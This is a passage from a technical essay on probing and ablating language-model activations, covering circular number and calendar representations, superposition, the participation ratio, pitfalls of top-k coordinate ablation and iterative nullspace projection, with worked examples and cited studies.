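| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The regression predicts 3.5 for both 0 and 4. The circle puts 9 next to 0, but a regression can fit the digits accurately only if 0 and 9 are at opposite ends of a line. More training data wouldn't help, because this example has no noise to average out.

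A linear probe on the same circle can answer some yes-or-no questions but not others. A straight line through the circle separates the digits below 5 from the rest, so a probe for "5 or more" is always right. Odd and even digits alternate around the circle, so a linear probe for "odd" can be at most 60% accurate.

Extra dimensions solve this problem. Suppose the activation also has a second circle, which the digits go around twice, and one direction that is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. With these five dimensions, a linear probe can read whether the digit is odd, and the R-squared for its value rises to 0.84. After subtracting their mean, the activations for the ten digits span at most nine dimensions. If they span all nine, a linear regression is exact. The number of dimensions a digit needs therefore depends on what later layers have to read from it.

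### Numbers in language models

Language models seem to represent decimal digits on circles like this one. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the numbers up to 2,000. For each digit of a number, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the cosine and sine of the digit's angle. The probes recovered every digit of 91% of held-out numbers for Llama and 92% for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

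A single circle with a place for each of the 2,000 numbers worked less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring numbers on it are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for digits, so a small error gives the wrong number.

Levy and Geva also tried all the other bases from 2 to 14. Base 5 reached 67% and 72%, and none of the rest exceeded 16%. This comparison is unfair to small bases because a number up to 2,000 can have 11 binary digits but only four decimal ones. If a probe read each of 11 binary digits with 85% accuracy and independent errors, it would get the whole number right only 17% of the time. But bases 11 to 14 need no more digits than base 10 and still scored at most 12%, so base 10 stands out.

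The opposite point on a digit's circle is the digit plus 5, modulo 10. Levy and Geva moved digits to that point in Llama's activations while the model worked on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The output changed exactly as intended 10% to 15% of the time, and about half the results were at least close. A randomly chosen number would be right 0.1% of the time. They acknowledge that the model might hold other, redundant representations of the number, or that some of the information had already propagated before the layer they changed.

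A probe can read the whole number if it combines many waves. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify numbers from 0 to 999, with weights that had to follow sine waves of learned frequencies. When tested on ordinary sentences containing numbers that were not in the training set, the probes were more than 90% accurate for most combinations of layer and model. Most scores below 80% came from a model's first or last layer, where information about a number was spread over most of the probe's internal features. In the middle layers, it was in only a few.

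Number embeddings can have a strong repeating pattern even when a linear probe can't read the digits from them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM on the same text and compared their embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Both had a clear pattern that repeated every ten numbers. A linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with about 87% accuracy, but it did no better than chance on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM's pattern was stronger. The strength of the pattern depends on how far apart the average embeddings for the ten digits are. A probe also needs the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit to be close together, and in the LSTM they varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped.

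### Weekdays and months

Weekdays and months also form circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found them in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic. The circles aren't completely flat. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the months also rise and fall along a third direction.

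*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't calculate on these circles. When the prompt asks for the month six months after August, a probe finds a circle of months at the token for August. But the model does the calculation at the last token, in layer 18, where the paper found no reliable circle of months. There the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and later layers convert 14 to February. So a circle at one token isn't good evidence about the form the network uses to compute at another.

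Feucht and colleagues also searched for the subspace that held each variable. They tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. The largest size usually worked best, so these variables may need more dimensions than the search allowed.

### A character count on a curve

The values of a count that doesn't wrap around can also lie along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to compute the number of characters in the current line from tokens of varying length.

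A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted this count with an R-squared of 0.985, even though the model does not store the count as a length along one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of the variance among them.

The regression succeeds because a curve in six dimensions can bend a lot and still move almost steadily along one direction. You therefore can't detect the curve from the regression's accuracy. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R-squared of 0.985 would mean a typical error of about 5 characters, and a classifier with one class per count, which could follow any curve, also had a typical error of 5.

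Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace with its average for a different count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

One reason they give for needing more than a single direction is resolution. If character counts were equally spaced along a line, the activation for 150 characters would need a component 150 times as long as the one for a single character, and rescaling inside the network would squeeze the large values together.

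The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention compares vectors by their dot product. If both numbers were lengths along one direction, the dot product would just be the count times the width, which keeps growing as the count rises. On a circle, let α be the angle for the count and β the angle for the width. Rotating the width back by a small angle ε gives

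(cos α, sin α) · (cos(β − ε), sin(β − ε)) = cos(α − β + ε)

This is largest when α = β − ε, that is, when the count is slightly below the width and the line is almost full. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the two curves relative to each other in this way.

In February 2026, the research group T-Tech repeated the geometric part of the study on open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports the following results for the layer where the regression worked best in each model.

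| Model | Best layer | R-squared | Variance of the averages in the top three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Most of these models also have a smooth curve, but it mostly fits into three dimensions. The count is harder to read than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the best layer is never among the first two. Some of these differences may come from the texts. T-Tech wrapped every document at 150 characters, while Gurnee and colleagues used 28 widths from 15 to 150.

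GPT-2 has the weakest curve, and models in its family correctly predicted at most 20% of line breaks, compared with 64% for Pythia 410M. T-Tech didn't change any activations, so the replication doesn't show that the open models use their curves.

Gemma 3 4B has the most compact averages in the table but an R-squared of only 0.491. Averaging removes the variation between activations with the same count, and that variation can make the count hard to read from a single activation.

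### More variables than dimensions

Superposition means that a network stores more variables than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, and the activation has only two coordinates:

h = x₁(1, 0) + x₂(−0.5, 0.87) + x₃(−0.5, −0.87)

where 0.87 stands for √3/2. The first coordinate is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. If at most one of the variables is 1 at a time, this coordinate is 1 when x₁ is on and 0 or −0.5 otherwise, so a linear probe reads x₁ perfectly. If all three are 1, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when all three are 0. No probe can tell these two cases apart.

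Superposition works best for variables that are rarely active together, because variables that share directions cause errors only when they occur together. Saurez and colleagues apply this argument to a language model's vocabulary, which has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors for different tokens have to share directions.

The errors can be small in a large network. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about 1/64. If 50 other variables are active with strength 1, together they add noise of about 0.11 to the reading of a variable that also has strength 1. A linear probe can easily work despite this noise, but it will do worse on inputs where many more variables are active.

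Removing one variable's direction can damage the others. In the small example, deleting the first coordinate removes x₁ but leaves only 0.87(x₂ − x₃), so x₂ and x₃ cancel when both are 1.

The line-break study found similar interference between values of a single variable. The average activations for 150 counts can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions. Their similarity is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts beyond that. A probe for one count therefore also responds weakly to some distant counts.

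Papailiopoulos's trained SUBLEQ network may not need superposition, since it has more coordinates per token than the hand-built Loom, which handles many more instructions. But nothing in its training requires it to represent its variables separately.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio gives a single number for how many dimensions a set of activations fills:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

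Here λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal directions, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations are uncorrelated along them. If m of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is m. If one variance is 100 and another 99 are 1, the ratio is about 3.9. Rotating the activations doesn't change the ratio, but it would if the formula used the variances of individual coordinates.

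The participation ratio describes the activations as a whole, not any one variable in them. Suppose a variable has variance 0.01 along one direction, while 100 other directions each contain unrelated noise with variance 1. The participation ratio is about 100, although the variable occupies a single direction.

The participation ratio can also understate how many dimensions carry readable information. Suppose one of 256 uncorrelated coordinates has a variance of 400 and each of the others has a variance of 1. The participation ratio is only 2.7, but the other 255 coordinates could still hold dozens of variables that a probe can read.

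A researcher can average the activations for each value of one variable, as Gurnee and colleagues did, and compute the ratio from those averages. The ratio is exactly 2 for the ten digits on a circle and 1 for ten digits along a line. It is always 1 for a yes-or-no variable, because two averages lie on a line, even if moving along that line changes every coordinate. The averages leave out the variation around them, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee that a probe can read the variable.

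## What does ablating the top-k dimensions measure?

Top-k dimension ablation removes the k coordinates that matter most for a variable and measures how well a probe, or the network itself, performs without them. If a probe fails after losing a few coordinates, the variable was concentrated in them. If it still works after losing hundreds, the variable is spread across many coordinates, or the activation holds several copies of it. The result also depends on how researchers rank the coordinates, what values they substitute, and which score they report.

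### The procedure

1. Fit a probe for the variable on training examples.
2. Use the same examples to rank the coordinates by importance.
3. Remove the k highest-ranked coordinates from every activation, or keep only those k and remove the rest.
4. Score the result on held-out examples.
5. Repeat for other values of k and for random sets of k coordinates, and plot the scores against k.

Removing k coordinates and keeping only those k can give very different impressions of how much they matter if the activation holds several copies of the variable. A probe needs only one copy, so it can read the variable from the k coordinates alone and can still read it after they are removed.

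The ranking must not use the test examples, because that would inflate the probe's accuracy. Suppose an activation has 256 coordinates of noise and the labels are random. If a researcher picks the 16 coordinates that best match the labels of 1,000 examples and scores a probe on those same examples, the probe's accuracy will be about 61% instead of 50%.

There are three common ways to do the scoring in step 4.

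| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Frozen probe | How much this particular probe relies on the removed coordinates |
| Refitted probe | How well any linear probe can read the variable from the coordinates that remain |
| The network's own output | How much the rest of the network's computation depends on the removed coordinates |

Ablation can affect a frozen probe's accuracy, a refitted probe's accuracy and the network's output differently. Suppose two coordinates both equal the variable, and the probe puts all its weight on the first. Ablating the first coordinate reduces the frozen probe to chance, but a refitted probe is still perfect. The network's output might not change at all, either because later layers use the second copy or because they use neither.

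In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ran all three kinds of test on LSTM networks that translated text or predicted the next word. They zeroed coordinates and rescored the existing probe, trained new probes on selected coordinates, and zeroed coordinates inside the networks to measure how much translation or prediction worsened.

The number of dimensions that seem necessary also depends on how the probe is scored. In Loom, the program counter takes up ten coordinates. If all counter values were equally common, a regression on only the five highest bits would have an R-squared of 0.999, but it could find the exact value only 3% of the time. Finding the exact value every time would require all ten coordinates.

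### Zero or the mean?

Removing a coordinate means setting it to the same value on every input, usually zero or its mean. A refitted probe does equally well either way, because its constant b can absorb any fixed value. The choice matters for a frozen probe, because its b can't change. If coordinate i has mean μᵢ and probe weight wᵢ, zeroing it changes the probe's average score by −wᵢμᵢ, while replacing it with its mean leaves the average score unchanged.

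This shift can be large. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a coordinate in the last layer of the language model XLNet with an average value of 180. The other 767 coordinates averaged −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If a frozen logistic probe had a weight of 0.02 on the large coordinate, zeroing that coordinate would lower the score by about 3.6 on a typical input, turning a predicted probability of 50% into 3%. The probe's accuracy could fall to chance even if the coordinate carried no information about the variable. Checking the AUC would reveal the mistake, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which is the same for zeroing and mean replacement.

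Zeroing can also disturb a network in ways unrelated to the variable. Many layers begin by dividing the activation by its overall size. In an activation like XLNet's, almost all of that size comes from the one large coordinate, so zeroing it before the division would make the other 767 coordinates come out about eight times larger than they otherwise would.

Replacing a value with its mean isn't always neutral either. In the SUBLEQ network of Giannou and colleagues, each bit of the program counter is +1 or −1, so its mean is about 0 if both are equally common. The network's layers never normally receive a 0 there. If one bit were set to 0, two addresses would match the counter equally well, and the attention head would fetch a blend of two instructions.

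### One coordinate or 256

A small example shows what we can and can't learn from the curve. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let an activation have 256 coordinates, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. In the concentrated version, the first coordinate is 4y plus noise and the other 255 are only noise. In the distributed version, every coordinate is 0.25y plus noise.

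If m coordinates each contain the variable with strength s, the best probe adds them up. The signal grows in proportion to m and the noise only to √m, so

accuracy = Φ(s√m)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Both versions give Φ(4), or 99.997%. The table shows what happens when the researcher removes the most important coordinates first.

| Coordinates removed | Coordinates left | Concentrated | Distributed |
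|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 1 | 255 | 50% | 99.997% |
| 128 | 128 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 192 | 64 | 50% | 97.7% |
| 240 | 16 | 50% | 84.1% |
| 255 | 1 | 50% | 59.9% |

Frozen and refitted probes give the same numbers here because the noise is independent and the remaining weights are still the best ones after each removal.

The distributed variable lies along a single direction, the one with 1/16 in every entry, even though it is spread across all 256 coordinates. Projecting out that direction removes 0.25y from every coordinate and leaves only noise, so accuracy falls to 50%, just as it did for the concentrated variable after losing one coordinate. A rotation of the axes would turn either version into the other. The curve therefore measures how concentrated a variable is in a chosen basis, not how many directions it needs.

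Removing random sets of coordinates gives a useful comparison for the curve. For the distributed variable, removing 128 random coordinates leaves accuracy at 99.8%, the same as removing the top 128. For the concentrated variable, a random set of 128 includes the important coordinate in half the trials. Accuracy is 50% in those trials and 99.997% in the rest. The mean of 75% matches neither outcome, so the graph should show the spread across random sets as well as the mean.

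Random sets don't correct for differences in strength between coordinates, though. Real variables rarely have exactly equal strength in every coordinate, and a ranking puts the strongest ones first. Suppose the variable has total strength 4 along a random direction in the same 256 dimensions. By chance, some coordinates will have several times the strength of others. With a perfect ranking, the top 16 coordinates alone then give about 99% accuracy, compared with 84.1% when the strength is equal everywhere. Removing the top 128 leaves about 86%, compared with 99.8% when the strength is equal.

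Reaching 99% accuracy with 16 of 256 coordinates isn't, on its own, evidence that the network favours particular coordinates. A fairer baseline is to rotate the activations randomly, rank the new coordinates and plot the accuracy curve again. If the curve for the original coordinates isn't clearly different, the variable is no more concentrated in them than in randomly rotated coordinates.

Projecting out one direction can greatly reduce how well a linear probe reads a variable from real activations. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) hand-scored 636 short sentences on a scale from despair to inner peace and fitted ridge regressions to predict the scores from the sentences' embeddings. On one embedding model, the R-squared fell from 0.791 to 0.499 after Zhao projected out the probe's direction and refitted, but only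 to 0.789 after projecting out a direction fitted to shuffled scores. A single direction thus accounted for much of what the probe could read, although that direction may have had nonzero weight on every coordinate. The scores remained partly readable, as is common after removing a decoding direction.

### Ranking by probe weight

The simplest ranking sorts coordinates by the absolute size of their probe weights. One of its several problems is that a weight depends on the scale of its coordinate. If one coordinate is 10y plus noise of standard deviation 10, and another is y plus noise of standard deviation 1, they are equally informative about y. But the best probe gives the first a tenth of the weight, because its values are ten times as large. To correct for this, a researcher can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the probe, or multiply each weight by that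 standard deviation afterwards.

Correlated coordinates are harder to deal with. Suppose coordinate A is y + n₁, and ten other coordinates, B₁ to B₁₀, all equal y + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are independent noise with standard deviation 1. Each of the eleven is equally informative on its own. Ridge regression with a very small penalty gives A a weight of 0.33 and splits another 0.33 equally among the B coordinates, so A ranks far above each of them, at 0.33 to 0.033.

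Removing A lowers accuracy from 92% to 84%. Accuracy then stays at 84% as the B coordinates are removed one at a time, until removing the last one lowers it to 50%. The copies cause a long flat stretch in the curve, which could make the B coordinates look irrelevant.

The lasso, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, can put the whole 0.33 on a single copy, say B₁, and give the other nine a weight of zero. If the researcher then removes A and B₁, the frozen probe falls to 50% because all its remaining weights are zero, but a refitted probe still reaches 84% using the remaining copies.

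Dalvi and colleagues combined both penalties, a method known as the elastic net. Their probe minimised

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The λ₁ term concentrates weight on a few individual coordinates, and the λ₂ term spreads it over groups of correlated ones. Setting both to 0.00001 lowered the accuracy of a probe for English parts of speech only from 94.0% to 93.4%. Because many settings give nearly the same accuracy, accuracy alone can't determine which ranking is right.

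In these networks, Dalvi and colleagues found that open word classes such as verbs are much more distributed than closed ones such as conjunctions. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar contrast in later language models, where verbs are spread over many coordinates and interjections over fewer.

This difference may partly reflect vocabulary rather than grammar. A language has thousands of verbs but only a handful of conjunctions, so a probe can recognise conjunctions by learning a few words. Giving each word its most frequent tag scored 91.6% on English parts of speech, and the probe on the translation network scored 93.5%, so most of the probe's accuracy could come from recognising words. A control task with random labels would help separate the two explanations. If random labels that cover more words also spread over more coordinates, the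 difference isn't specific to grammar.

When a variable has more than two values, the weights for the different values have to be combined to rank the coordinates. Dalvi and colleagues took the top coordinates for each value in turn. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this gives each value the same number of places in the ranking, however many coordinates matter for it. If ten coordinates matter for one value and only two for another, the first ten places go to five coordinates for each, so three useless coordinates rank above five useful ones. Antverg and Belinkov got better results by averaging each coordinate's absolute weight over all the values.

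The same problem would arise for a program counter with eight values if one value were much easier to recognise than the rest. Plotting a separate curve for each value would show whether this happens.

### Searching for a small set that works

Another approach is to start with no coordinates and look for the smallest set from which the variable can be read. There are about 10²⁵ ways to choose 16 coordinates from 256, which is too many to test, so researchers use shortcuts.

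Intrinsic probing, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues proposed in 2020, selects coordinates one at a time. As Antverg and Belinkov describe it, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations for each value of the variable, picks the most informative coordinate, and then repeatedly adds the coordinate that contributes the most information beyond those already chosen. The Gaussian assumption makes this fast because the distributions only need to be fitted once. To get the distribution for any subset of coordinates, you delete the other coordinates' entries from the mean and covariance.

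An ordinary linear probe would need a new fit for each candidate. Antverg and Belinkov say this would take 768! fits for activations with 768 coordinates, but that is the number of possible rankings, and adding the best coordinate at each step doesn't require trying them all. It takes 768 fits to choose the first coordinate, 767 to choose the second and so on, for a total of 295,296 fits for a complete ranking or 37,175 for the top 50. That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible with small probes.

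Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that a few coordinates were enough for most of their grammatical tasks. They also noted that their method assumes Gaussian values, so it can miss an informative coordinate whose values aren't Gaussian. A coordinate that encodes a bit as +1 or −1, as in Loom, is far from Gaussian over all inputs, though with noise it may be close to Gaussian for each value of the bit.

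Adding one coordinate at a time can also miss good combinations. Take the earlier two-coordinate example, where the second coordinate cancels the noise in the first, and add a third:

h₁ = y + n, h₂ = n, h₃ = y + m

where n has a standard deviation of 2 and m a standard deviation of 1. The best single coordinate is h₃, with 84% accuracy. The best partner for h₃ is h₁, and together they give 87%. But h₁ and h₂ together give 100%. A search that has already committed to h₃ never considers that pair on its own.

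A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. Gurnee and colleagues applied such probes to language models in 2023. The aim is to choose the k coordinates jointly, so an exact search with k = 2 would find h₁ and h₂ in this example. Antverg and Belinkov note that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A researcher with thousands of coordinates would probably still need to narrow them down with a ranking first.

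The three methods differ mainly in what they leave open.

| Method | How it chooses coordinates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one fitted probe | Largest absolute weights first | Depends on scale, penalty and correlated coordinates |
| Intrinsic probing | Adds the most useful coordinate at each step | Assumes Gaussian values and can miss combinations |
| k-sparse probe | Searches for the best k together | An exact search is too slow for large k |

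All of them look for a sufficient set of coordinates, so they can miss other copies of the variable. To find out how much of the activation contains the variable, a researcher still has to remove the chosen coordinates, refit the probe and see what is left.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Many researchers judge a ranking of coordinates by the accuracy of the probe that produced it when the probe uses only the top k. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking, so a bad ranking can score higher than a good one if its probe is better.

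To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov tested a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with each of seven rankings of the coordinates. Three rankings came from the linear probe's weights, the Gaussian probe, and a method that uses no probe. The other four were the reverses of those three and a random order. The activations came from layers 2, 7 and 12 of M-BERT, a multilingual language model with 768 coordinates per activation. The probes predicted grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number in nine languages. They tested every pairing of probe and ranking on 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

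The ranking without a probe uses the average activation for each value of the property. If the property has two values, the importance of a coordinate is the distance between its two averages, which is the size of its entry in the encoding direction. If the property has more values, the importance is the sum of these distances over all pairs of values.

In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of coordinates. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random coordinates, or even with those ranked worst, than the linear probe was with its own best coordinates. In other cases, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it even when using random or reversed rankings.

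Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's surprising successes to memorisation. The probe had lower selectivity than the linear probe once it had enough coordinates, and its surprising successes included most of the part-of-speech tasks, where remembering common words helps. It failed where few or no informative coordinates had Gaussian values.

When the linear probe could use only a few coordinates, it was more accurate with those chosen by the Gaussian method than with those that had its own largest weights. With more coordinates, ranking them by its own weights worked better. The Gaussian method adds coordinates one at a time, so it is good at finding the first few, while the linear probe is fitted to all 768 at once, so each weight reflects how useful a coordinate is when combined with the other 767.

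This suggests that a SUBLEQ experiment should compare rankings using the same probe, and compare probes using the same coordinates. The reversed ranking is an easy extra control, because a ranking that does no better than its reverse contains no useful information about importance.

### Removing coordinates inside the network

Antverg and Belinkov then used the network's output as the score. They changed the top k coordinates for every word with the property in question, ran the remaining layers of M-BERT, and looked at which word it predicted at each position.

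Zeroing about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually caused no increase in errors. When errors did appear, the network mostly predicted common words such as "and", and after 600 to 700 coordinates were zeroed it mostly predicted punctuation. It rarely produced the same word in a different tense or gender. In some cases, zeroing the coordinates ranked least important changed the property more effectively than zeroing those ranked most important.

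This is less surprising given that Antverg and Belinkov didn't hide any words from M-BERT, so its task at each position was to repeat a word it had just read. Several hundred coordinates can easily be enough to identify a word, and the word's identity usually determines its tense or gender.

They had more success with shifting the coordinates towards the average for another value. If q(z) is the average activation for the current value z, and q(z′) the average for the desired value z′, each chosen coordinate changes by

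hᵢ ← hᵢ + αᵢ (qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z))

with αᵢ equal to 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and falling to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates made the network predict the same word with a different gender 37% of the time, with a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates never had that effect and produced only 1% errors.

A factor of 8 moves a coordinate eight times as far as the typical difference between masculine and feminine words, so the network may be reacting to values it would never produce on its own. Still, the shifts show that a network can respond strongly to coordinates whose removal has almost no effect. A flat curve when coordinates are zeroed is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores a variable.

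Ranking coordinates by differences between averages usually gave the best results in M-BERT. For grammatical number in Spanish in layer 12, this ranking reached 40% of the intended changes with 80 coordinates, while the linear probe's ranking reached 23% with 150 and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that ranking by differences between averages tends to select the coordinates that the network uses.

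But the test favours this ranking, because each coordinate is shifted in proportion to the difference between averages, and the top-ranked coordinates are those where that difference is largest. For the same k, this ranking therefore moves the activation further than the others do, which could also explain why it caused more unintended errors. A fairer comparison would scale all the shifts to the same total length. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear probe's ranking did about as well as this one.

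### A sweep that doesn't rise steadily

Giving a frozen probe more coordinates doesn't always help. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) describes a version of the language model Gemma 3 27B that can process each token up to four times before producing the next one. The extra passes correct some answers but make others wrong. Aviss therefore trained a probe to determine, after each pass on the first token of the answer, whether the model should stop. The probe has a small hidden layer but behaves almost like a linear one.

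On 198 difficult science questions, always stopping after one pass gives 101 correct answers, and perfect decisions about whether to stop would give 121. The full probe, which reads 5,376 coordinates at layer 15, gets 117. Aviss ranked the coordinates by their weights, kept the top k, set the others to zero, and ran the same probe without refitting it.

| Coordinates kept | Correct answers | Correct answers spoiled by extra passes | Possible corrections missed |
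|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 750 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 761 | 117 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 117 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,500 | 99 | 22 | 0 |
| 5,376 | 117 | 0 | 4 |

With 1,500 coordinates, the probe did worse than with 500, and slightly worse than always stopping after one pass. Every mistake it made was to let the model continue when it should have stopped. We would expect this if zeroing the other coordinates had lowered the probe's score by a similar amount on every question.

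Aviss also attributes the collapse to a shift relative to the threshold, caused by including some coordinates without the others that normally balance them. Replacing the removed coordinates with their means, or choosing a new threshold for each k, would test this. If either restored the score, the 1,500 coordinates would still contain the information, and the collapse would be due only to the frozen probe's calibration.

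Aviss then started from the top 761 coordinates and tried removing them one at a time, lowest-ranked first. A coordinate stayed out if the probe still got 117 answers right, with none spoiled and four corrections missed. This left 107 coordinates, about 2% of the total. They are scattered across the whole activation, and zeroing any of them changes the result.

The figure of 107 depends on how the search was done, so it isn't a count of the coordinates that contain the variable. The criterion is strict: a coordinate counts as essential if removing it changes the outcome of even one question. By the same criterion, keeping 1,000 coordinates fails, although it gives as many correct answers as the full probe. The result also depends on the order of removal. If two coordinates are interchangeable, the first one tested is removed and the second then counts as essential. Aviss found the starting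 point of 761 with a binary search between 750 and 775, which is reliable only if the curve changes from failure to success once, but this curve goes back and forth.

The weights were only a rough guide to which coordinates the probe needed. Of the 100 highest-ranked coordinates, 57 were dispensable, while 21 of the essential coordinates ranked between 500 and 761.

The 107 coordinates could also partly reflect how the frozen probe memorised its training examples. Aviss trained it with 5,376 inputs but only 357 examples, and the test questions included those it was trained on.

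To check for this, Aviss trained a linear probe on just the 107 coordinates, holding out one question at a time. It recognised 39 (81%) of the 48 held-out questions where the model should stop, while the original probe on all coordinates recognised 29 (60%). The smaller set therefore seems to contain a cleaner signal.

However, the comparison has two weaknesses. Aviss had chosen the 107 coordinates using all the questions, including the ones later held out, which gave the new probe an advantage that the original one lacked. The new probe also seems to have predicted "stop" more often, since its p-value implies a rate of about 53% of all cases, compared with 37% for the original. A probe that predicts "stop" more often will correctly classify more of the cases where stopping is right. Choosing the coordinates again inside each fold, without the held-out question, would fix the first problem,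 and scoring with the AUC would fix the second.

### Large coordinates that matter little

Some rankings use no labels and treat the coordinates with the largest values or the highest variance as the most important. This works badly in trained transformers, because a few of their coordinates have enormous values.

Timkey and van Schijndel studied the effect on cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two activations u and v are:

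cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate's contribution is easy to calculate. The paper measured these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four language models with 768 coordinates. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average similarity. This made random pairs of tokens look almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.98.

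These coordinates are large and also vary between tokens, so they affect which pairs are more alike than others. A large but constant coordinate would only raise every similarity. In XLNet's last layer and layer 11 of BERT, which tokens counted as similar depended almost entirely on one coordinate out of 768. When Timkey and van Schijndel left out the largest contributor, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones in XLNet and 4.6% in BERT.

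They then zeroed each coordinate in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between influence on similarity and effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Across the models, these coordinates often affected the predictions more than ordinary ones did, but much less than their size would suggest. Many of them responded mainly to full stops or to the first token of the text.

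For top-k ablation, large values and high variance are therefore poor substitutes for a ranking based on the variable. Even ranking dimensions by the distance between their averages for the two values of the variable can mislead, because it ignores noise. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in one dimension, with noise of standard deviation 100, and by 0.5 in another, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The first dimension ranks higher, but a probe that reads only that dimension gets 50.2% accuracy, while one that reads only the second gets 99.4%.

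Of the corrections Timkey and van Schijndel tried, standardising each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) worked best. This made cosine similarity agree better with human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer, including the last ones, where earlier researchers had thought the representations got worse. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the large coordinates also had extreme variance.

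Standardising the activations makes probe weights comparable across coordinates. It also sets each coordinate's mean to zero, so zeroing a coordinate no longer shifts a frozen probe's average score. To test the effect of ablation on the network's output, the researcher has to convert the activations back to their original scale before running the remaining layers.

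## How many directions must be removed before a variable becomes unreadable?

Removing one well-chosen direction is always enough to make a yes-or-no variable unreadable to linear probes, and for a variable with K values it takes at most K − 1. Yet researchers who remove the directions their probes find often have to remove a hundred or more. The number depends on which directions they remove, so a high count doesn't show that a variable is spread over many dimensions.

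### Removing one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the usual way of counting, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They wanted to remove information such as gender from text representations. For a variable with two values, the procedure is:

1. Fit a linear probe and scale its weight vector to length 1, which gives w.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along w: h ← h − (w·h)w.
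3. Fit a new probe to the result.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

The nullspace in the name is the set of activations for which the probe's weighted sum is zero, and step 2 moves every activation into that set. Each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n directions when each probe has one weight vector. A probe for K values has K weight vectors, so one round can remove several directions.

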